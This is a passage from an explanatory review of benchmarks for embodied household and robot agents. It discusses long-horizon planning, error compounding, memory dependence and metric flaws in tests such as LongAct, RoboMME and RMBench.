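They also removed the messages that tell an agent whether its last action worked and, if not, why. On the basic tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. With only 50 tasks, those drops amount to five and four tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

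An agent can also catch a mistake before making it. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model proposed several possible actions at each step, a second model, the verifier, scored them, and the agent carried out the one with the highest score. This raised the success rate from 65% to 71% on LangR, a household rearrangement test, and from 44% to 49% on EB-ALFRED. The LangR result is the stronger evidence because it comes from 800 instructions, compared with 300 for EB-ALFRED.

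The verifier had to be trained on examples of mistakes, because an ordinary model in the same role gave no improvement. The available demonstrations contained only successes, so the researchers used another language model to insert errors into them, such as trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) addressed the same lack of failed examples by letting its agent attempt the training tasks, then using the simulator's internal records to work out what the agent should have done at each point.

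Singhi and colleagues report their largest relative gain, 36%, on the hardest tasks, which involve several objects and many steps. The compounding formula predicts this, because avoiding the same share of errors helps more on a longer task. However, those tasks also differed from the training tasks, so length may not be the only reason.

### Ten errands can be easy to plan

A long job can need almost no planning. Suppose a robot has ten unrelated errands, such as putting a book on a shelf and taking a towel to the bathroom. It can complete them in any of 3,628,800 orders. A bad order wastes time on walking, but the robot can still finish by going down the list and handling one errand at a time.

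Planning gets harder when one chore changes what the robot can or should do about another:

| Connection between chores | Example | What happens if the robot plans one chore at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Required order | The robot has to wash the sheets and make the bed | It makes the bed with the dirty sheets and has to strip it again |
| Shared tool | Bread needs the oven at 230°C, and meringues need it at 100°C | It bakes them together and ruins one of them |
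| Deadline | It is 5:15, dinner is at 7:00, and the roast takes 90 minutes | It tidies up for half an hour first, and the roast is ready at 7:15 |
| Irreversible action | A cake needs six eggs, there are only six, and someone has also asked for boiled eggs | It puts all six in the cake |

In all four examples, a robot could carry out every action correctly and still get a bad result. Making its actions more reliable wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the plan.

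ALFRED includes two of these connections in a small way. An agent has to heat a potato before putting it down, and it can slice an apple it needed whole. But the required order falls within a single familiar chore, so a stored plan can supply it. The only deadline is the step limit, and no second chore needs the microwave.

Full-task success can't distinguish a set of separate errands from a chain in which each step depends on the last. If a robot succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it completes everything 35% of the time in both cases. Partial credit does differ. With separate errands, the robot completes 90% of them on average. In a chain where one failure blocks everything after it, it completes only 59%:

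(0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^10) / 10 ≈ 0.59

Partial credit can therefore show whether one failure tends to cause others, but it doesn't explain why the robot failed. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such scores mix errors of understanding, vision, movement and handling. Because a program outside the robot calculates the scores, they also don't show whether the robot detected that a step had failed.

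Dependencies don't always make a task harder, either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ET-Plan-Bench*, used language models to generate household tasks with and without a required order, and tested GPT-4 on them in simulated homes:

| Task | GPT-4's success | Average length of the action sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 73.8% | 17.0 |
| Move one object, described by its position | 49.7% | 24.1 |
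| Move several objects in any order | 56.7% | 38.3 |
| Move several objects in a required order | 58.6% | 43.4 |

Handling several objects lowered success by 17 points. This is close to the drop expected from two independent errands that each succeed 73.8% of the time (0.738^2 ≈ 54%). Requiring a particular order made almost no further difference. Describing the object by its position, such as a box on a particular shelf, lowered success by 24 points, even though the sequences were much shorter.

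The required orders in this test were simple. In one of the paper's examples, the agent puts an object into a container and then puts both into a second container, so the order is almost explicit in the goal. The robot in the oven example has to work out for itself that the bread and meringues conflict, and these results don't show whether GPT-4 could have done that.

### EmbodiedBench's longer tasks

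Yang and colleagues describe long-horizon planning as the hardest of the six abilities they tested in EmbodiedBench. "Long" means something different in each of the benchmark's three sets of long-horizon tasks. In EB-ALFRED, the reference solution takes more than 15 high-level steps. In EB-Habitat, which uses another home simulator, the agent must move several objects. In EB-Navigation, the target is out of sight when the agent starts.

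All 24 models scored lower on EB-Habitat's longer tasks than on its basic ones, often by a wide margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 96% to 58%, and GPT-4o from 86% to 64%. But in one of the longer tasks, the agent must move a Rubik's Cube and a wrench to one counter and a bowl to a table. These are three separate errands, so the lower score could come entirely from having three chances to fail. The longer tasks also weren't the hardest for the strongest models. GPT-4o completed only 36% of the tasks that described objects by their position.

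On EB-ALFRED, 21 of the 24 models did worse on the longer tasks, but three did slightly better. One of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 68% on the basic tasks and 70% on the longer ones. If the longer tasks took twice as many steps and success depended only on the number of steps, its score would have fallen to about 46%.

One likely reason it didn't is that some errors happen once per task, however many steps the task has. An agent that misreads which object to fetch will fail a short task as well as a long one. The instructions for the longer tasks may also have helped by spelling out more of the plan. A sample instruction from the longer set tells the agent to pick up a knife, slice an apple, leave the knife in a bowl, heat a slice and put it on the table, which gives most of the plan in order. A sample from the basic set asks for washed lettuce in the refrigerator, and the agent has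 to work out that it needs the sink.

Some of the drop in scores on the longer tasks may also come from running out of steps. Agents had 30 steps per task in both sets, so a task that needs 8 steps left 22 for searching and fixing mistakes, while one that needs 20 left only 10. A fair comparison would give each task a step limit in proportion to its length. Step limits could affect scores on much longer tests such as LongAct too.

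### Seven chores with missing objects and faulty memories

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tests planning by changing what the robot knows and what it finds, rather than just adding steps. It has seven household tasks, built in the Habitat simulator. In one, the robot must heat some bread, take it to a desk with a bottle of water and a clean towel, and turn off the living-room lights. In another, it must wash two glasses with soap, fill them, and set them out for guests with a white plate.

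The robot starts each task with a memory of the home, which may be accurate, missing relevant facts, or out of date. For example, it may remember a jug on the dining table when the jug is now in the fridge.

The home comes in up to five versions. In the standard version, everything the robot needs is present and easy to reach. The other versions replace an object with an acceptable substitute, remove it, hide it in closed furniture, or add irrelevant objects. When an object is missing, the robot should look in the likely places, report that it isn't there, and finish the rest of the job. The scoring leaves out any requirement that the missing object makes impossible.

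Muriki and colleagues adapted three planning methods, all using the language model GPT-5.6 Luna and the same twelve high-level skills:

- **ReAct** chooses one skill at a time and sees the result before choosing the next.
- **VLM-TAMP** has the model write a list of sub-goals, and planning software turns them into actions.
- **Tru-POMDP** keeps a weighted set of guesses about the goal and the location of unseen objects, and searches ahead for an action that suits them.

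Each method attempted 90 combinations of task, home and memory five times, for 1,350 runs across all methods. Besides full-task success and partial credit, the researchers report an efficiency score similar to ALFRED's path-weighted partial credit, but it counts the high-level skills the robot attempts and compares them with a person's demonstration instead of a planner's. If the robot meets four of five requirements in 25 skill attempts and the person needed 20, it scores 0.8 × 20/25 = 0.64.

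| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-task success | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Partial credit | 72% | 51% | 56% |
| Efficiency score, accurate memory | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Efficiency score, incomplete memory | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Efficiency score, outdated memory | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

ReAct did best overall and clearly benefited from an accurate memory. Oddly, the other two did best with an outdated one. Muriki and colleagues suggest that finding something out of place may prompt a robot to explore and replan, but they haven't established this. Chance may also explain part of the result, because each efficiency score averages 150 runs and a gap of 0.06 or 0.08 is not much larger than the likely random variation. ReAct's drop from 0.71 to 0.52 is too large to dismiss as chance.

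Missing and hidden objects lowered the efficiency of all three methods. ReAct lost 14 points when an object was missing and 19 when it was hidden. In some failed runs with a missing object, it kept returning to places it had already searched. Retrying helps when a grasp fails, but not when the object isn't in the house. A robot therefore needs to judge when to retry and when to stop, and a test in which every object is present doesn't measure whether it can.

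The researchers also wrote rules to detect particular errors in the record of each run. The percentages below are shares of all runs, and a run can contain several kinds of error:

| Error | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a required action | 20.4% | 32.7% | 24.4% |
| Found an object but never put it where it belonged | 12.9% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| Put an object in the wrong place | 29.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
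| Did a required step too late | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tried an action before it was possible | 46.0% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
| Repeated the same action or sequence several times in a row | 2.4% | 30.2% | 41.1% |

ReAct was the most likely to attempt impossible actions, such as picking up an object before walking over to it. It still completed the most tasks and rarely got stuck repeating itself, probably because it received feedback after each failure and tried something else. Under a strict limit on failed actions, ReAct might have lost much of its lead.

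VLM-TAMP avoided most of those impossible actions, but in some runs it worked through its list of sub-goals and stopped without checking whether the whole task was done. Tru-POMDP's results partly reflect a more basic fault. In 80 of its 450 runs, it produced no usable guess about the goal and stopped before taking any action. The comparison therefore tests these particular adaptations of the methods, and other versions might do better.

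The robot rarely did steps in the wrong order, but it often forgot steps or put objects in the wrong place. The main difficulty on these tasks was keeping track of everything the person had asked for. But the tasks also gave the robot few chances to get the order wrong. It has to wash a glass before filling it, but it can turn off the lights before or after delivering the bread, and no two chores need the oven at the same time.

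## What happened when one benchmark made the tasks much longer?

LongAct, released in May 2026, gives an agent about nine household goals in a single task. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) say they built it because earlier household tests were too short to measure planning and memory. Their best agent earned 59% partial credit and completed 16% of the tasks. But their experiments suggest that much of the difficulty came from the individual goals. Removing one kind of memory did not change how many goals the agent met.

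### Nine goals in one home

LongAct has 300 tasks set in more than 100 computer-generated, multi-room homes. The tasks cover cleaning and tidying, preparing for work or study, rest and entertainment, and cooking and dining. In one, the agent has to put a laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, bring a cup of coffee and switch on the desk lamp. The agent isn't told where the laptop is or what to do first.

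To create the tasks, GPT-5 suggested objects and how they should end up. People then combined these suggestions into household routines and wrote a checklist for each routine. A second group checked the results. Every task has a detailed instruction and a concise one that is closer to how people talk.

ALFRED also has free-form instructions, according to Zhu and colleagues' comparison table. But people composed LongAct's goals for each home, so seven stored plans would not cover its tasks. Many of the individual goals, such as putting an object on a desk, would still fit a simple pattern.

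The agent receives camera images, the distance to everything in view and a labelled outline of each object, so it has much less to recognise for itself. It moves 5 centimetres or turns 30° at a time and can take up to 16,000 steps. At the end, a program compares the home with the checklist, which covers where objects are and whether they are open, switched on, sliced, cooked or filled.

LongAct's partial credit is stricter than ALFRED's because it counts the share of objects that are entirely right, whereas ALFRED counts individual facts. If a mug should be on the desk and full of coffee, an empty mug on the desk gets half credit under ALFRED's rule and none under LongAct's. This may be why GPT-5's overall score of 59.0% is lower than all its listed scores for individual types of operation, which range from 60.0% for slicing to 82.9% for switching things on and off.

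### How much longer the tasks are

Zhu and colleagues say that a task takes a person over 500 steps and an agent over 2,000, but in their results the human tester averaged about 432, made up of 376 steps of walking and turning and 56.5 object interactions. The figure of over 500 may come from a different way of counting. LongAct's efficiency score counts one step for every 25 centimetres walked, but the simulator moves the agent only 5 centimetres at a time, so the same walk takes five times as many simulator actions.

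Wandering inflates the agents' step count. GPT-5 averaged about 2,007 steps, and all but 25 were walking or turning. It took more than five times as many navigation steps as the person and handled objects less than half as often. An 8-billion-parameter model working on its own averaged 2,598 navigation steps and 0.26 object interactions, so in most runs it never touched an object.

These figures need converting before they can be compared with ALFRED's average of 50 steps, because the two benchmarks count turns differently. According to *Learning to Act with Affordance-Aware Multimodal Neural SLAM* (2022), an ALFRED move is 25 centimetres, the same as in LongAct, but an ALFRED turn is 90°, which LongAct would count as three steps. *LangNav* (2023) makes a similar adjustment, merging four ALFRED moves into one so that the routes resemble those in Room-to-Room.

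The paper doesn't say how many of the person's navigation steps were turns, but a few assumptions give a range:

| Share of navigation steps spent turning | Human total in ALFRED's units | Compared with ALFRED's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 432 | 8.7 times |
| One third | 349 | 7.0 times |
| All | 182 | 3.6 times |

The first and last rows are impossible extremes, so about seven times is a reasonable guess. That guess is still somewhat high, because LongAct's tester had to look for things and the planner that Shridhar and colleagues used did not.

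The person needed about 48 steps per goal by LongAct's count, close to the length of one ALFRED chore. A LongAct task is therefore roughly nine short chores in a larger home.

The comparison with BEHAVIOR-1K is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues give its average task length as 150 steps, based on the human demonstrations from the 2025 competition. Those demonstrations average about 11,900 motor commands, so a step must be something much larger than one command, but the paper doesn't explain what.

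### The HoloMind agent

Zhu and colleagues also built an agent, HoloMind, which adds planning, memory and error-checking software to a vision-language model. A high-level planner splits the instruction into goals and records which goals depend on others. A low-level planner breaks the current goal into stages, such as finding the mug and picking it up. An executor carries out each stage using ready-made functions for navigating and handling objects.

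A critic checks for failures and can let the agent continue, suggest a small correction or send the problem back to a planner. In one run, the agent couldn't slice some bread, and the critic inferred that the bread had to be on a surface first.

HoloMind has two main memories. Its spatial memory is a three-dimensional map of the home, with pictures of each object from several angles. Its episodic memory records what the agent is holding, which stages it has finished and any rules it has learned, such as that it can hold only one object at a time.

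### The results

These are the scores for the detailed instructions:

| | Partial credit | Full-task success | Navigation steps | Object interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 92.9% | 66.7% | 376 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% | 1,982 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% | 1,692 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5-mini with HoloMind | 38.4% | 9.0% | 2,304 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with HoloMind | 24.5% | 3.0% | 1,896 | 30.6 |
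| Qwen3-VL-2B with HoloMind | 7.2% | 0% | 844 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% | 2,981 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.7% | 0% | 2,598 | 0.26 |

The human result is useful for comparison but imprecise, because Zhu and colleagues don't say how many tasks it covers. Two-thirds could mean 6 successes out of 9 or 200 out of 300. Although the tester could reread the instruction at any time, a third of the human runs failed, usually with most of the objects right, so full-task success is a demanding standard here.

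The agents completed more whole tasks than one would expect from their partial credit. If every task had nine objects and GPT-5 got each one right 59% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than 1% of tasks. It completed 16%, so its successes were concentrated in certain runs, perhaps because some tasks are shorter or easier, or because an early mistake spoils several goals at once. In one such mistake shown in the paper, the agent put a book in the wrong place without noticing, got confused when it went to fetch a second book, and gave up.

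HoloMind raised Qwen3-VL-32B's partial credit from 6.1% to 51.2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure around a model can matter as much as its size. But *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that LongAct evaluates complete agents rather than models alone. On its own, the model rarely got as far as handling an object. HoloMind gave it a map and ready-made navigation functions as well as planners, and no experiment removed the map or the functions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better planning.

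The paper also says HoloMind reduces the reliance on large models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored about eight times as high as the 8-billion-parameter one without HoloMind, and about twice as high with it. But the gap between them grew from 5 to 27 percentage points, so using a larger model still helped a great deal.

Scores fell sharply with the concise instructions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their plans only after something failed. An agent that has to guess what "get ready to study" involves would do better to look around the bedroom first to see what is missing.

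### Where the agents went wrong

Zhu and colleagues had a language model label about 300 checklist items that the agent got wrong:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Execution: not reaching the right position, or handling an object wrongly | 46.3% |
| Planning: splitting up or ordering the goals wrongly | 27.7% |
| Perception and memory: not finding an object, or recalling the wrong one | 26.0% |

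The percentages depend on that model's judgement, but execution errors are the largest share by a wide margin. This is awkward for a benchmark meant to isolate planning from the details of movement. If GPT-5's errors divide in the same way, perfect planning would raise its partial credit from 59% to about 70%, while perfect execution would raise it to about 78%.

A second experiment shows which kind of planning mattered. Zhu and colleagues ran HoloMind with the 8-billion-parameter model in every role, then upgraded one role at a time to the 32-billion-parameter model:

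| Role upgraded | Partial credit |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5% |
| High-level planner | 26.3% |
| Executor | 27.1% |
| Critic | 28.5% |
| Low-level planner | 42.8% |
| All | 51.2% |

The low-level planner handles one goal at a time, much as an agent in ALFRED does. Upgrading it added 18 points, two-thirds of the gain from upgrading everything. Upgrading the high-level planner, which organises the whole task, added only 2. For this agent, the difficulty of a nine-goal task lay mostly in working out how to achieve each goal.

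An agent still benefits from having a high-level planner divide a long instruction into parts. When Zhu and colleagues removed the planner from the larger version of HoloMind, partial credit fell from 51.2% to 32.6%. But the small model could divide instructions nearly as well as the large one.

That would make sense if most goals are independent of one another. In the study task, the agent can switch on the lamp before or after it fetches the coffee. Some goals interact, such as putting the pens in the mug and the mug on the desk. The paper doesn't report how many goals in a typical task depend on one another, so its scores can't show how well agents handle conflicts like the one over the shared oven in the previous section.

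Removing the critic hurt performance the most. Partial credit fell to 29.2%, and the average number of object interactions rose from 29 to 222, probably in large part because the agent repeated failed actions. A short task with a strict limit on failed actions would have ended many of those runs early, so LongAct shows more clearly how well an agent recovers.

### Removing one kind of memory

If long tasks depend on memory, an agent without its record of the task so far should complete fewer goals. Zhu and colleagues tested this by removing HoloMind's episodic memory:

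| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | With episodic memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Full-task success | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Navigation steps | 1,692 | 2,221 |
| Object interactions | 28.7 | 36.3 |

The rise in full-task success without episodic memory is probably due to chance. The success rates in these experiments all match whole numbers of runs out of 107, so Zhu and colleagues seem to have used about a third of the tasks. The agent would then have completed 16 tasks with episodic memory and 19 without it. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 5 percentage points, nearly twice the difference itself.

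The partial-credit result is more informative but still imprecise. If the standard deviation of scores across runs is 30 points, which is plausible, the difference between two averages of 107 runs has a standard error of about 4 points. Episodic memory is therefore unlikely to provide a large benefit, but it could raise or lower the average score by a few points.

Without the memory, the agent took 31% more navigation steps, presumably because it went back to places it had already searched. LongAct's step limit was generous enough that the agent still finished as many goals. The extra steps might have lowered its score if the limit had been tighter or if the scoring had accounted for how long a person would have to wait.

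The agent also kept its spatial memory, which could replace part of the missing record. If the map shows the laptop on the bedroom desk, the agent can tell that it has already delivered the laptop. A quarter of the labelled errors involved finding or recalling objects, so spatial memory may matter a lot in LongAct, but Zhu and colleagues never tested the agent without it.

Memory has a much larger effect when a task requires it. On Swap T, a robot-handling task tested in *AgentMem* (2026), an agent succeeded 78.7% of the time with its full memory and 12.7% with only its current window of observations. *EMBER-Bench* (2026), a household memory test, sets a minimum length for its tasks but doesn't count length as evidence that they need memory, which it checks separately.

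### Does Improvement Rate measure learning?

LongAct also introduces a score called Improvement Rate, which is meant to show whether an agent gets better as it works through a task. It starts with a graph of the agent's partial credit over time and works as follows:

1. Cut the run into k equal parts and fit a straight line to the graph in each part. Each line's slope shows how quickly the agent was earning credit.
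2. Fit another line through those k slopes. Its slope, a_k, is positive if the agent was earning credit faster towards the end.
3. Repeat this for every k from 2 to some maximum n, and average the results:

Improvement Rate = (a_2 + a_3 + … + a_n) / (n − 1)

With two parts, a_2 is simply the second slope minus the first. Suppose an agent has eight chores. Six take 100 steps each and two take 300 each, so the whole job takes 1,200 steps. The agent learns nothing along the way, and each chore takes the same time whenever it is done. Using chores finished per 100 steps as an approximation of each slope:

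| Order | First 600 steps | Last 600 steps | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick chores first | 6 chores | 2 chores | 1.00 to 0.33, so −0.67 |
| Slow chores first | 2 chores | 6 chores | 0.33 to 1.00, so +0.67 |

The agent appears to get worse in one case and better in the other, although only the order has changed. Exploration has a similar effect. An agent that spends its first few hundred steps finding out where things are earns no credit at first and then earns it quickly. It has learned the home's layout, which is useful, but it hasn't become better at chores. An agent that works at a good, steady pace from the start gets an Improvement Rate of about zero.

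The Improvement Rate also rises with the amount of credit earned. An agent that earns credit at the same times as another, but half as much each time, gets half the Improvement Rate. This helps explain why the person (1.78), GPT-5 (1.70) and Qwen3-VL-32B (1.61) have the highest values. GPT-5 is unlikely to have learned almost as much during a task as the person did.

The models without HoloMind had slightly negative values, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that errors build up over time. But the smaller of these models earned less than 1% of the available credit, and an agent that switches on a nearby lamp and then wanders for 2,500 steps would also get a negative value.

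Removing episodic memory lowered the Improvement Rate from 1.64 to 1.11 while partial credit stayed the same, so the amount of credit can't explain the drop. Run length could explain much of it, because the formula measures slopes per step. A run that is 31% longer has lower slopes even if its graph has the same shape, and that alone would reduce 1.64 to about 1.25.

A better test of learning would give the agent similar chores early and late in a task, vary their order between runs, and compare how many steps each took. If, whichever cup came first, the agent needed 80 steps to put away the first and 40 to put away a similar one later, it would have learned something.

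### Newer models and connected chores

There appear to be no LongAct results for models newer than GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, so the scores above are probably out of date. Feng and colleagues asked models 230 questions about planning in physical settings, such as how to rearrange objects or order actions that depend on each other. Qwen3-VL-30B, a close relative of the model in HoloMind, answered 15.7% correctly. The later Qwen3.8-27B answered 74.8% correctly, and the best model 81.7%. These questions required no movement, so they don't show how well the models would carry out a plan over hundreds of steps.

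Huang and colleagues tested newer models on sequences that do require movement. In CALVIN, a robot-arm test, each run has five goals in a row, and each goal starts from the state the previous one left. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached the first goal in seven or eight of their ten runs, but Astra reached the third in seven and Opus in only four. Across all ten models, 18 of 100 runs reached the fourth goal and 9 reached the fifth. Many runs also contained faulty robot code, so the drop across goals doesn't measure planning alone.

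A short sequence can be difficult if its parts depend on each other. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests robots on hospital chores with five connected sub-tasks each. For example, if the robot parks a trolley slightly off its mark, it has to allow for that when it picks up the instruments on the trolley. Three recent models made 15 runs in total. All passed the first sub-task, which came with extra guidance, but only 8 passed the second, 4 the third and 2 all five. A run ended at its first failure, whereas a LongAct agent can carry on and earn credit for other goals, so the scores aren't comparable.

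In one chore, a card in the first picture names the pair of forceps the robot must leave on the trolley. The harness then removes that picture from the model's history, so the model has to write down which pair to leave. Six runs reached the next sub-task, where the robot had to take the other pair, and in two of them it took the pair named on the card instead. Six runs is a very small sample, and Jena and colleagues have so far tested only one of their 40 links between sub-tasks to confirm that the later sub-task depends on the earlier one.

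## How much memory does a single short task require?

An agent can often complete a short household task by remembering a few facts, such as which cupboards it has searched and whether it has heated the potato. The number of facts it needs depends mostly on what it can't see, and much less on the task's length. This is within-episode memory, which covers the current run but not earlier days.

### Measuring memory dependence

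A task depends on memory if an agent that uses its whole history can do better than any agent that sees only recent observations. The size of the dependence is the gap between two scores:

memory gap at k = best score using the full history − best score using only the last k observations

In the earlier example of two coffee cups, one of which contains dissolved sugar, an agent that remembers where the sugar went always picks the right cup, while an agent that sees only the current image is right half the time. The gap at k = 1 is 50 points. If the cups stand for an hour and the agent gets one image a second, the gap stays at 50 points until the window covers about 3,600 images, then falls to zero. When the task is moving forty plates into an open dishwasher, the gap is already zero at k = 1.

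The gap also depends on the scoring rules. As in LongAct, a generous step limit may hide poor memory by giving the agent time to search the same places again.

*RMBench*, a memory test for two-armed robots, uses a related measure: the fewest past observations an agent must keep to act optimally, if it can choose which ones. The coffee task needs only one, the image of the sugar going in, even if that image is an hour old. The paper labels tasks M(0) if they need no past observations, M(1) if they need one, and M(n) if they need several.

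To label a task, annotators list the moments when the current view allows more than one sensible action. They then find the earlier events that settle each choice and count those that aren't redundant. Ten people who had only the written instructions agreed with the designers' labels 96% of the time on average, and the lowest individual rate was 80%.

Read literally, the definition lets an agent keep any image, so the agent could use its choice as a code. For example, it could keep one with the arm raised to mean "two presses so far". The annotators avoid this loophole by counting events instead of images.

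### Checking whether a task needs memory

In long tasks, the relevant information often stays in view. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several robot benchmarks and found that in two of the longest, RoboCerebra and CALVIN, an agent could usually choose its next action from the current view. Tasks average 2,972 steps in RoboCerebra and 584 in CALVIN. The memory tasks in an earlier version of MIKASA-Robo average only 72 steps.

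Researchers can check for memory dependence in several ways:

| Check | What they change | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the history | The agent sees only the current view | A lower score suggests it was using something no longer visible |
| Shuffle the history | The agent gets the same observations in random order | A lower score suggests it was using the order of events |
| Pair similar moments | Two runs look the same now but need different actions because of what happened earlier | An agent without memory can get both right only by luck |

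Removing an agent's history can exaggerate the need for memory, because an agent trained with a history may fail just from missing an input it expects. Training a second agent without a history is a fairer test. Removing the history can also understate the need, because an agent that uses its history poorly will perform only slightly worse when it is removed, even if the task is impossible without that history.

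Pairing avoids both problems because it tests the task itself. ALFRED contains a natural pair, since the views before and after microwaving look similar but call for different actions.

### Memory in Watch-and-Help, ALFWorld and ALFRED

Puig and colleagues tested how much of Alice's demonstration Bob needs to infer her goal in Watch-and-Help, using goals from a single activity:

| What Bob's software received | Precision | Recall |
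|---|---|---|
| The last observation only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The whole demonstration, as a series of scenes | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Alice's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Bob missed 25% of Alice's goal when he saw only the last scene of her demonstration, and 4% when he saw all of it. This makes sense because the last scene can show two plates on the table but not whether Alice put them there, while a list of her actions shows whether she did. But Bob's software receives the demonstration as a complete record, so the comparison doesn't test whether he can retain information while he acts.

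ALFWorld's agent has to retain information as it acts, because the game describes only its current location and the result of its last command. Shridhar and colleagues gave their agent two kinds of memory: a queue of the most recent distinct observations, and a recurrent state holding a fixed-size summary that the agent updated at every step.

They tested both kinds and report the results as learning curves. The recurrent state helped, particularly in familiar rooms, where keeping track of objects was useful. They also varied the length of the queue, down to zero. With a queue of zero, the agent received no observations at all, so that setting tests acting blind rather than forgetting.

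Another comparison removed the game's opening description, which lists every place the agent can go. Keeping the description helped the agent name places correctly in unseen rooms, but it may have been unnecessary in familiar ones. In *RMBench*'s terms, the description is one past observation worth keeping throughout the game. A current language model can be given the whole transcript of a ten-command game, so ALFWorld now tests very little of an agent's ability to choose what to remember.

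In ALFRED, more of the scene is out of view. *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Pashevich, Schmid and Sun, 2021) describes a 53-action task in which the agent has to put two vases on a cabinet. The agent sees a fireplace at the start and, 31 steps later, needs to know where that fireplace is. The directions also refer to "where you were standing previously", which doesn't help an agent that has no record of its route.

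Pashevich and colleagues built an agent that receives every image and action since the start of the run each time it chooses an action. It completed 38.4% of the test tasks in familiar rooms and 8.5% in unseen rooms, the best results at the time. The researchers conclude that encoding the full history was critical to solving tasks with several parts.

This conclusion comes from comparing an agent that keeps a full record of images with a recurrent agent, which keeps a compressed summary. The comparison supports keeping the full record over the summary, but it doesn't show how an agent with no memory would do. FILM, which built a map of the room instead of keeping every image, later did much better in unseen rooms.

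### RoboMME: the same view after different events

Dai and colleagues designed all 16 RoboMME tasks so that the same view can require different actions, depending on what happened earlier. A tabletop robot arm must act rather than answer questions. It may have to count repetitions, track hidden cubes as their containers swap places, pick up a previously highlighted object, or copy a movement from a video.

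The researchers trained versions of Pi0.5 with different kinds of memory and ran each on 50 episodes per task. They also tested a version that received the next step and the relevant object's location from the simulator. Its results give a rough estimate of how well a robot with near-perfect memory would do, though this version also had help finding objects.

| Task | Average steps | Current view only | Best memory version overall | Told what to do next |
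|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a pattern of straight movements | 208 | 3% | 54% | 97% |
| Move a cube a set number of times | 538 | 43% | 87% | 100% |
| Place a cube on, say, the second target used in a video | 1,134 | 26% | 32% | 100% |
| All 16 tasks | 481 | 18% | 45% | 84% |

The first task in the table is the shortest in RoboMME, and the third is the longest. Adding memory raised success by 51 points on the shortest but only 6 on the longest. The robot completed the longest task every time when the simulator supplied instructions, so the small gain reflects its own memory's failure to preserve the right information, not a lesser need for memory. Comparing one agent with and without memory can therefore badly understate how much a task depends on memory.

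People scored 90.5%, but they only had to choose the next action from a list, and software carried it out perfectly. Their score is a better measure of how well people remember the events than of how well they would control the robot.

The best kind of memory varied by task. Written sub-goals worked well for counting, while past images were better for copying movements. The results were similar on a real robot, which completed 4 of 40 trials without memory, 19 with written sub-goals and 25 with past images.

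### RMBench: remembering one event or several

In one of *RMBench*'s nine tasks, the robot moves a block from a pad to the centre of a table, presses a button, and returns the block to its pad. This is an M(1) task, because the robot needs to remember only the block's starting position. In an M(n) task, the robot tries different orders of coloured blocks until it finds the correct one, so it has to remember which orders it has tried.

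*Memory Without Curation* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that each run's random seed sets the objects' positions and colours and any hidden facts. The robot therefore can't learn one fixed answer. The scoring can also depend on order. In a task where the robot covers three blocks and then uncovers them by colour, it fails if it uncovers them in the wrong order.

The paper behind the benchmark also introduces Mem-0, a robot policy whose memories can be removed separately. One memory stores the first image of the current sub-task, another stores recent images, and a third stores a list of completed sub-tasks with an image of each result. On M(1) tasks, Mem-0 treats the whole run as one sub-task and doesn't use the list.

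| Policy | M(1) tasks | M(n) tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, without explicit memory | 14.4% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mem-0 | 52.8% | 28.5% | 42.0% |
| Mem-0 without the first image | 26.8% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Mem-0 without the list | Not used | 4.8% | – |

Without the first image, success at returning the block to its pad fell from 90% to 35%. On the M(n) tasks, the list mattered far more. Mem-0 also trained on labels marking the end of each sub-task, which Pi0.5 did not use, so Mem-0's lead isn't due to memory alone.

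More memory sometimes made the robot perform worse. In the task with the covered blocks, removing the first image raised success from 68% to 92%. The list already contained the information the robot needed, and the old image seems to have distracted it from the current position of the lids.

Some of the failures had little to do with memory. When Mem-0 received a signal from the simulator exactly when each sub-task ended, its success on M(n) tasks rose from 28.5% to 45.3%. Every policy scored zero on a button-counting task, because a press changed the camera image so little that the robot couldn't detect whether it had pressed the button.

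### ∞-THOR: clues hundreds of steps apart

∞-THOR uses the same simulator as ALFRED and joins many short chores into one long run, preserving each chore's changes to the room. Kim and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Beyond Needle(s) in the Embodied Haystack*, built 225 test runs averaging 627 steps and 18 sub-goals. Each run's final instruction involves one object from the first fifth of the run and another from the last fifth. In their example, the agent sees a tomato at step 16 and a countertop at step 560, and at step 670 it must put the tomato on the countertop.

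The benchmark has a question-answering test and an acting test. Some of the 1,303 questions depend on a single moment, such as which object the agent sliced. Others, such as how many times it moved a credit card, require several clues.

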